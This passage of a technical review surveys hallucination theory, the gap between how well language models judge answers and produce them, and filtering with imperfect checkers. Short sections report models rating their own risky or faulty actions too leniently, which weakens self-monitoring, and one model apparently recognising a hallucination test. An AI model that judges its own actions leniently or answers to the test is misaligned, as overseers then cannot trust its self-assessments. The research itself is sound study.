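| 99 | 13.6% | 26.6% | 99% |
| 362 | 49.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |

The bound is close to the actual error rate only when the model cannot tell which date is right. With nine wrong dates, the implied judgement is almost 99% accurate and nine outputs in ten are wrong.

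Real models have concentrated misconceptions of this kind. Gemma 2's answer "BMW" to the question about the Volvo B58 is one example, and many of the errors that remained after the comparison on SimpleQA are probably others. In the case with one wrong date, the comparison would return the right date a quarter of the time, return the wrong date a quarter of the time, and abstain otherwise, so half of the answers it returned would still be wrong.

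The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, but real text repeats some falsehoods many times. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce these falsehoods, and they therefore expect higher error rates. Post-training removes some of these errors, including common conspiracy theories.

### What follows from the theorem

For questions where errors greatly outnumber valid responses, the theorem implies that a model with a small δ must generate many errors if its implied judgement does badly on the Is-It-Valid problem. Equivalently, a calibrated model that makes few errors on such questions must have good implied judgement. For example, if a model's error rate on birthdays is 5% and its δ is 2%, then err_iiv is at most (5% + 2% + 0.55%)/2, or about 3.8%.

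A model with good implied judgement can still make many errors, as in the case of the two dates, and a model with poor implied judgement can make few errors if it abstains.

The theorem implies nothing about how a model answers when asked whether an output is valid, because the proof doesn't use those answers. For example, the model with two dates might always reject the wrong date when asked whether it is valid, or always accept it, with the same probabilities for the two dates, the same δ and the same error rate. A poor score on a benchmark of judging answers is therefore not evidence that the theorem forces the model to make errors, nor does a good score refute the theorem.

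Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give reasons to expect such differences in practice. A model's probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also cite a finding that post-trained models are more confident in the same answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. The verdict a model gives when asked therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer.

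To find out whether weak judgement limits a particular model, we would need to test its judgement on its own outputs. We could choose one type of question, sample several hundred outputs, and label each one as valid or not, using human reviewers or a reliable database. This gives the error rate. We could then record how many of the valid outputs and of the errors the model accepts, using whichever kind of judgement we care about. If it rejects most of its errors and accepts most of its valid outputs, it has judgement that it does not use when generating, and the remedy is to use that judgement. If it accepts most of its errors, more of the same judgement will not help, and the model needs information from elsewhere.

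The sample has to contain enough errors. A sample of 400 outputs with an error rate of 20% contains about 80 errors, so a measured false acceptance rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

Checking whether the theorem makes the errors unavoidable also requires δ, which is calculated from the model's probabilities and a sample of its training text. Outsiders rarely have both for commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

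### Asking about validity during training

The labels in such a test could also guide training, as Hanneke and co-authors proposed in 2018. Their learner receives valid examples, as in next-word training, but it can also submit any output to a *validity oracle*, such as a person who truthfully reports whether the output is valid. The oracle's answers are harder to obtain than examples, so the aim is to query it as few times as possible.

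*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) summarises and extends the earlier results. The learner has a finite list of candidate models, at least one of which never generates errors. It must produce a model whose loss exceeds that of the best error-free candidate by at most ε₁ and whose error rate is at most ε₂.

Hanneke and co-authors proved that if the learner has to choose one of the candidates, the number of questions it must ask can grow exponentially with 1/ε₁, however many valid examples it has. In the difficult case, every candidate puts much of its probability on outputs that the examples never cover, so the examples don't indicate whether those outputs are valid.

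A learner that may also construct a model outside the list needs far fewer. Their algorithm takes the candidate with the lowest loss among those that give no probability to any known error. It samples outputs from this candidate, asks the oracle about them, and repeats the process with the new information. For a list of M candidates, the number of questions is roughly

log M / (ε₁² · ε₂)

up to constants and smaller factors. Halving ε₁ multiplies this by four, whereas it would square a number that grows exponentially with 1/ε₁. Kalai and colleagues point out that the method needs a reasonable amount of data but is not computationally efficient.

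The algorithm's questions are about outputs that the candidate generates, so they quickly reveal concentrated misconceptions. In the two-date example, half of the samples are the wrong date, so ten questions would miss it only about one time in a thousand. Ten questions about dates drawn uniformly from the 364 wrong ones would miss it 97% of the time.

Rittler and Chaudhuri looked for situations where the learner can ask the oracle fewer questions. In one, the list of candidates includes the exact distribution that produced the training text, and the learner picks the candidate with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the examples. The learner then doesn't need to ask the oracle anything, and the number of examples required for a low error rate grows only in proportion to 1/ε₂.

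A candidate with an error rate above ε₂ puts less than 1 − ε₂ of its probability on valid outputs, so the chance that it fits n valid examples at least as well as the true distribution is at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ. With a million candidates and ε₂ = 1%, about 1,850 examples are enough to make it 99% certain that no candidate with an error rate above 1% fits them that well.

This is compatible with the first view, on which calibrated models invent birthdays even after training on error-free text. A list that is sure to include the true distribution needs a candidate for every possible assignment of birthdays to people. For a million people there are 365 to the power of a million assignments, and the natural logarithm of that number is 5.9 million. At ε₂ = 1%, the same calculation then requires about 590 million examples. Training on valid text alone works when the possibilities are few or follow a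 pattern, which is not the case for birthdays.

In the other situation, a fairly simple rule separates valid outputs from errors. The learner trains a model in the ordinary way, uses the oracle's answers to estimate the rule, and restricts the model to outputs that the estimated rule accepts. If models with a low loss already produce a fair share of valid outputs, the learner needs to ask the oracle roughly D/ε₂ questions. D is the *VC dimension* of the set of possible rules, the largest number of items that they can label in every possible combination. For grammar or code that must compile, D may be small compared with the number of possible outputs. For birthdays, D equals the number of people, so the learner would do better to ask for each person's birthday.

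## How well models judge compared with how well they generate

Researchers have to measure directly how accurately a model judges answers when asked, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not cover those verdicts. Their results for facts, mathematics, puzzles and code conflict. Some studies find that models judge answers far better than they produce them. Others find little difference, or find that models miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's.

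Davidson and colleagues suggest that the term "generator-verifier gap" covers several different gaps. For facts, judging means recognising an answer instead of recalling it. For puzzles and other computational tasks, checking a solution may take fewer steps than finding one. For taste, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Nobody can measure this last gap objectively, so most of the evidence is about facts and computation.

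### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The study by Davidson and colleagues covers facts with one right answer, such as the capital of France. They define a model's generative utility, U_G, as the average probability that it gives the right answer when asked for it. The verification utility, U_V, combines two rates:

U_V = (1 − α) · (share of right answers accepted) + α · (share of wrong answers rejected)

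Here α is the probability that the user proposes a wrong answer. The chance-corrected utility subtracts the score that a judge would get by accepting everything or by rejecting everything, whichever is higher:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

If one proposal in ten is wrong, a judge must score above 0.9 to be worth consulting. In the experiments, half of the proposals are wrong, so random guessing gets a U_V of 0.5 and a U_V′ of zero. When a model judges its own answers instead of a user's, α is the model's error rate.

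Outsiders rarely know how often a model has seen a real fact in training, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They had a language model write ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and trained eight open models on the sentences. The eight were a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

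The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They worded every yes-or-no question two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

All eight models learned to verify facts before they learned to generate them. For a while, a model could confirm the facts well above chance but hardly ever produce them. Generation then caught up with verification in most models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still verified better than it generated at the end of training. The training loss did not show when this gap opened or closed.

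This result depends partly on the false statements in the test, which paired the invented cure with a real disease such as malaria. A model that knows something about malaria can reject such a statement without having learned the new fact precisely. If the false statements had instead paired the invented disease with a different invented cure, the model might have learned to verify the fact later.

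Still, the result adds to the first view's account of arbitrary facts. A model can't judge whether a birthday is correct if the date never appeared in its training data, but if the date appeared a few times, the model may be able to recognise it before it can produce it.

In the next phase, the models trained on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

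In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to each fact and trained the models only on the rewritten sentences. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports seldom do either. Such an update reverses the usual gap, because the model gives users the current answer but would approve an outdated one written by another system.

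### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models behave in the same way by questioning three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about events from 2002 to 2024. They asked for closing values of the S&P 500 index, scores of NBA games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. The media write most about the index and least about old lottery numbers. The false versions were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2%, scores off by up to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers changed.

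The models could both produce and recognise the best-known events, but could do neither for the most obscure ones. For events in between, they recognised more than they could produce. For NBA games from around 2013, for example, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Suppose two people disagree about one of these scores, one of them is right, and they ask the model whether each version is correct. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong score 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, and they know they need to look the score up.

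Averaged over the three kinds of event, the results look different:

| Model | Gives the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Judging accuracy | Judging accuracy expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
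| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

The last column is a simple baseline. If a model produces and judges a share k of the facts correctly, and guesses when judging the rest, its judging accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A bias towards guessing yes or no doesn't change this, because its effects on right and wrong answers cancel out.

Five of the six models are within two points of this baseline, and GPT 5.4 Nano is below it. On average, then, these models show no sign of judging facts better than they recall them. Davidson and colleagues report a 28-point gap between judging and generation accuracy for GPT 5.4, but they don't correct it for chance. They also report that the gap widens in smaller models, but guessing alone produces a gap of (1 − k)/2, which grows as a model knows less.

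The basketball games from around 2013 are an exception. GPT 5.4 judges them with 84% accuracy, well above the 75% expected from guessing. Since its overall average matches the guessing baseline, it must fall below that baseline on other events.

Here too, the models' measured ability to judge depends on the choice of wrong answers. If the false index values had been off by 30% instead of up to 2%, the same models would probably have seemed much better judges.

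GPT 5.4 Nano declined most requests to state the less well-known facts, but no model ever declined to judge a statement. In at least one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to identify its task as probably a test for hallucinations, so some verdicts may be guesses about the test rather than about the event.

### Filtering a model's own answers

*Mind the Gap* measures judgement by what it adds to generation. A model answers a question many times, a judge decides which answers to keep, and the gap is

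gap = (accuracy of the answers kept) − (accuracy of all the answers)

The gap needs no correction for chance, because a judge that keeps every answer, or keeps answers at random, has an expected gap of zero. But a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from filtering. The paper therefore also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question. If filtering raises the accuracy on a question from 90% to 95%, the gap is 5 percentage points and the relative gap is 50%.

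The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from judging their own answers with nearly all the prompting methods, although they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of pretraining computation, as long as the model explained its reasoning before scoring an answer. The absolute gap did not show this trend.

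How models were asked to judge their answers had a large effect. When they scored their answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Different ways of asking also caught different errors. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points from the best single method, but 7.7 points when an answer had to pass two kinds of check.

Repeating the process helped only briefly. When Qwen-1.5 models trained on the GSM8K answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. This early flattening fits the exponential curves of Sun and colleagues. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a large batch of samples was less likely to contain a correct answer, perhaps because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely produced.

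Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but the smaller Qwen-2 models in *Mind the Gap* could not do it reliably. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 2% of the time, or two or three times in 128 attempts, so there were correct grids for filtering to select. The smaller models may have seen many examples of people checking arithmetic during training, but few of people checking sudoku.

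On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered only 41% of the questions correctly. This seems to contradict the finding that models learn to verify facts first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. That can't fully explain the result for a model that gets most of the questions wrong, but it may have hardly seen many of the facts it got wrong, and so could neither generate nor verify them.

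Another reason is how the gap is measured. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another wrongly, and always recognises which answer is wrong. Its gap is zero, because none of its samples for the second question is correct, so filtering can't help. Yet if it abstained whenever it rejected its own answer, it would make no errors. A gap of zero on factual questions therefore shows only that the model's judgement can't be used to find better answers, not that it is useless.

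### Difficult problems and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues examined how the problem, the generator and the judge each affect the verdict. They collected 64 answers from every model to each of 4,444 problems, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Judges were better at accepting correct answers when the problem was easy, but how well they rejected wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty. This is partly because they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which removes the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. When judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time.

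On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, judges did worse than guessing. Using a stronger model as the judge therefore helps least on hard problems, where people most need help.

How often a judge rejected wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every one of them got wrong at least once, so the difference is not simply due to strong models failing on different problems. Weak models' solutions often contain contradictions or visible slips. When a strong model misses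 a case early on, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with the mistake, leaving no obvious error for the judge to detect.

Filtering answers brought weaker generators closer to stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. Filtering raised the strongest generators' accuracy by at most 10 points.

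*Hard2Verify* appears to give a more hopeful result for difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the steps of their own solutions. For each model, the share of steps on which it agreed with the human annotators was larger than the share it had got right. The paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

However, a judge that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that are right, so it would match the generator without checking anything. A real judge's agreement exceeds this share by the number of errors it catches minus the number of correct steps it rejects, as a fraction of all steps. The result therefore shows that when these models rejected a step, they were right more often than wrong, which is a much weaker claim than that verifying is easier than generating.

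### Judges from the same family and from other families

The measurements so far mostly pair one model with itself, or with a few others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. They measured what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

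Verifier gain resembles the gap in *Mind the Gap*, but it pools all the questions in a dataset. In the example with two questions, all the accepted answers are right, compared with half of all the answers, so the verifier gain is 50 points but the gap in *Mind the Gap* is zero. Verifier gain suits a system that may abstain, while the other measure suits one that must answer every question.

Lu and colleagues let small models answer each question up to ten times, stopping when a judge accepted an answer and keeping the last attempt if it accepted none. Verifier gain predicted the improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

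Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from a judge in the same family, such as a larger version of the same model, and most from a judge in another family. This is partly because judges tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

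Better problem solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they did not improve their own answers more than weaker ones did. Measuring only judging accuracy would have hidden this, because a strong model gives mostly correct answers and can judge them accurately by approving nearly all of them.

Gains were also larger for school mathematics, competition mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT than for questions on science, social science and common knowledge, where judging an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. 3SAT is a logic puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds.

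Matrix multiplication belonged to the second group. Lu and colleagues say this is because a proposed product can't be checked faster than it can be calculated. Multiplying both sides by a random vector is a faster check, but a model has to come up with it. As with sudoku, how well a model judges depends on the method it actually follows.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Jie Huang and co-authors showed in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make it worse. Ryo Kamoi and co-authors then reviewed the field and found no successful self-correction based on feedback from a prompted model, except in tasks unusually well suited to it.

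Around the same time, Peter West and co-authors described a "generative AI paradox", in which models seemed better at creating outputs than at understanding them. Davidson and colleagues point out that those tasks differed in kind from recalling facts, and consider it an open question why the direction of the gap varies by task.

When a model fails to correct an error, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may simply not look for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. The measure is

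blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own response rather than the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user makes the error, and 30% of the time when the error is in its own response, has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but did not correct them in their own text.

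Tsui traces this to the examples that developers use in post-training. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,300 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the test was mostly mathematical and almost none of the examples were.

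Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. But every item in the test contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was one of the failures the early studies found.

The result was also much weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as the user's errors, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. To correct most of the rest, the models probably needed better judgement or more information, not just a prompt to look again.

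Where a text appears also affects its ratings. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk. The model sometimes rated an action presented in a user message in a new conversation, and sometimes rated it in the same response that had produced it or in the next response.

The models rated code changes meant to fix real software problems. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen change that passed the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that failed, was 0.99 when the rating was given in a new conversation, 0.92 in the following response and 0.89 in the same response. The main change was that the models rated faulty code too highly.

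An AUROC of 0.89 still shows fairly good judgement, so a coding agent that reviews its own patch in the same conversation may catch many faults. But individual ratings could change completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after disclosing it. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

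Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from other models will therefore overestimate how well it monitors itself. *Cross-Context Review* recommends having a model review its work in a new session, which should remove this bias but doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

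### Reasoning before the answer

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves judgement. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, the models recalled no more facts. GPT 5.4 Mini's acceptance of right answers rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of wrong ones fell from 54% to 43%. It had mostly become more inclined to accept answers. The smallest Gemini model became less inclined to accept them, and its judging accuracy fell slightly. Khullar and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce models' bias towards their own actions.

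Tsui, however, found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot for planted errors. These results are compatible, because reasoning can help a model find a mistake in a calculation but can't supply a basketball score that the model never learned, and it doesn't necessarily change how the model rates an action it has already taken.

Reasoning also makes the gap harder to measure, because a model that reasons can check its work before it gives an answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which checked their work while solving a problem, gained almost nothing from judging the finished answer.

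*Mind the Gap* found larger relative gaps in stronger models, while Lu and colleagues found that stronger models improved their own answers least. This may be because *Mind the Gap* used only base models, which seldom check their work unprompted. A reasoning model does some of its judging before it answers, so a small gap may mean that it has already used its judgement rather than that it has none.

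Counting phrases doesn't show that the checks helped. Tsui's results for Qwen3-14B are more direct evidence, because users can switch the model's reasoning on and off. After a planted error in its own response, the model reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it.

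## How much an imperfect checker lowers the error rate

A checker that sometimes accepts incorrect outputs and rejects correct ones can still be a useful filter if users see only the outputs it accepts. The error rate among those outputs depends on how often the generator is right, how often the checker accepts correct outputs, and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

### The filtering rule

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are valid, t the checker's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. Out of all outputs, a share p · t is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p) · f is wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives

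odds that an accepted output is valid = p/(1 − p) × t/f

If a fraction p of the generator's outputs are valid, the odds that an output is valid are p/(1 − p). Odds of 3 mean three valid outputs for every error, so 75% are valid. Keeping only the outputs the checker accepts multiplies these odds by t/f, where t is the fraction of valid outputs it accepts and f is the fraction of invalid outputs it accepts.

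Suppose 40% of a generator's outputs are valid, and the checker accepts 90% of the valid outputs and 20% of the errors. The odds that an output is valid are 2/3 before checking. Among accepted outputs, the odds are 4.5 times higher (0.9/0.2), so they become 3, and 75% of the accepted outputs are valid.

Now suppose only 1% of the outputs are valid. Out of 10,000 outputs, the same checker accepts 90 of the 100 valid ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 errors. About 4% of the outputs it accepts are valid.

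Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a formula for the errors that remain when a system samples until the checker accepts an output. If s = p · t + (1 − p) · f is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, filtering removes a fraction p · (t − f)/s of the generator's error rate. In the case with 40% valid outputs, filtering removes 58% of the error rate, lowering it from 60% to 25%. In the case with 1% valid outputs, it removes only about 3%.

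### Abstaining or trying again

When the checker rejects an output, the system can abstain or generate another. The table shows what users receive in the 40% case.

| Procedure | Valid answer | Error | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One attempt, then abstain | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Up to five attempts, then abstain | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Attempts until the checker accepts one | 75% | 25% | 0% |

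With a single attempt, the error rate falls from 60% to 12%, but the system abstains on more than half of the questions. Further attempts turn abstentions into answers, and a quarter of these answers are wrong. In all three procedures that use the checker, 75% of accepted outputs are valid.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for up to N attempts:

chance of a valid answer = (p · t/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

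The first factor, the share of accepted outputs that are valid, does not depend on N. The second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, approaches 1 as N grows. In the case with 1% valid outputs, resampling therefore never raises the chance of getting a valid accepted output above about 4%. The formula assumes that attempts at a question are independent and that p, t and f are the same for each.

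False rejections make the system slower. It needs an average of 1/s attempts to get an output accepted, or about 2.1 in the 40% case. A checker that accepts 45% of valid outputs and 10% of errors has the same ratio t/f, so 75% of the outputs it accepts are still valid, but the system needs twice as many attempts.

The extra attempts a stricter checker requires can be worthwhile when valid outputs are rare. If only 1% of outputs are valid, a stricter checker that accepts 50% of valid outputs and 1% of errors raises the valid share of accepted outputs from 4% to 34%, but it also raises the average number of attempts from 5 to 67. If a checker never accepts an error, as with a program that checks formal proofs, every accepted output is valid. Such a checker would need 111 attempts on average in the same case if it accepted 90% of valid outputs.

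If the system has only one attempt, every false rejection loses a correct answer. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When a model filtered the agent's patches at a fixed threshold, the share of issues fixed fell to 25.1%, so the filter had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. This measure counts an abstention as a failure, so it ignores the benefit of stopping bad patches. By the same measure, no filter worked best for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

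### Why more attempts can make the answers worse

The 40% may be an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose the generator is right 79% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the other half. If the system makes one attempt at each question, 75% of the accepted answers are valid, as before, because most of them are answers to easy questions. If it keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, it also answers all the hard questions, and the share of valid answers is 94% on the easy questions and 4% on the hard ones, or 49% overall.

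Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. Their checker was the set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to determine which of the accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For many models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could have let them match GPT-4o.

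Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make if errors are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, and an accepted program with a bug lost up to 8. When the penalty for a bug was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in this test, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. If the penalty for bugs was large enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

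A simple model in their appendix shows why the limit is so low. It uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. If the tests accept the first attempt, it has an 84% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 58% if they reject the first attempt and accept the second, and to 42% if they reject two and accept the third. This is because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and therefore that the next accepted program is wrong.

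These models are now old. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. But in Iyengar's analysis of 17 models on the same tasks, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, was higher for strong models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

The filtering rule reconciles the two results. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a generator is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its incorrect programs, 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a generator is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its incorrect programs, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. The tests miss a larger share of the better generator's errors, but it makes so few errors that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct.

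When a checker gives a score, developers can partly correct for its tendency to accept more wrong answers from a larger model. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as checkers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. The difference disappeared once each Llama model had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Tests that only pass or fail a program can't be adjusted this way because they have no threshold.

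Iyengar also built a planner that estimates these rates from a small labelled sample and decides how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how strictly to check each attempt. On new tasks, versions of the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan in at least one setting.

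### Coverage and picking the best of N

Instead of taking the first accepted output, a system can generate N candidates and choose the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-N*. It can succeed only if at least one candidate is valid, and the chance of that is the *coverage*,

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage here is a probability, unlike the coverage coefficient in the theory of sharpening. If 1% of outputs are valid, 100 candidates have a coverage of 63%, meaning a 63% chance that at least one is valid.

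The formula applies to a single question, and using an average p for many questions overestimates coverage. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%, but the measured success rates give 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

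With thousands of attempts, coverage on these problems reaches 98%, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% of them right. Part of such a gap may be luck, since pure guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options reaches 94% coverage after ten attempts.

If the scores were perfect, best-of-N would succeed as often as coverage allows. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, worked out how much of the gain an imperfect score preserves in an idealised case. Suppose that each candidate has a true quality G and a score P, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

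G = ρ · P + noise

where the noise is independent of the scores. Choosing the candidate with the highest score reveals nothing about its noise, which therefore averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is ρ times the expected highest score, and since a perfect checker has ρ = 1, an imperfect one achieves a fraction ρ of the perfect checker's gain.

A perfect checker picking the best of 10 candidates gains an average of 1.54 standard deviations over the mean. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 gains only 0.77, and needs about 570 candidates to gain 1.54. Reddy M and Karmakar approximate the number of candidates an imperfect checker needs to match a perfect one with N candidates as N^(1/ρ²), where ρ is the imperfect checker's correlation. Here the approximation gives 10,000 rather than 570. They warn that it is accurate only for very large N.

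The rule requires independent candidates and a correlation that holds at the top of the range as well as in the middle. Answers that are simply right or wrong do not follow a normal distribution. When Reddy M and Karmakar tested the rule on programs they could run, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect checker's result with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 candidates because they ranked the best ones well. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to the gain outside the idealised case.

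For large N, accuracy depends on how the checker treats the outputs with the highest scores. As a developer raises the threshold, t and f both fall, and plotting one against the other gives the checker's *ROC curve*. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-N-Reroll* that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy on each question, both for best-of-N and for resampling until a score passes a threshold. Resampling is more accurate for the same amount of computation, but the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as computation increases.

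By the filtering rule, that limit depends on the ratio t/f at very strict thresholds. A small number of candidates reveals little about this part of the curve. This fits another of their results, that accuracy at low computation generally cannot predict accuracy at high computation. Adding candidates can even make the chosen output worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the chosen output's shortfall from the best achievable quality grows with the square root of N, the number of candidates, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output that the checker badly overrates.

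### Combining weak checkers

If two checkers make their mistakes independently, accepting only the outputs that both accept multiplies their ratios of valid outputs accepted to errors accepted. For example, if each checker accepts 90% of valid outputs and 20% of errors, each has a ratio of 4.5, and together they raise the odds that an output is valid by a factor of about 20. If 40% of the generator's outputs are valid, then 75% of the outputs one checker accepts are valid, compared with 93% of those both accept. If only 1% of the generator's outputs are valid, these figures are 4% and 17%.

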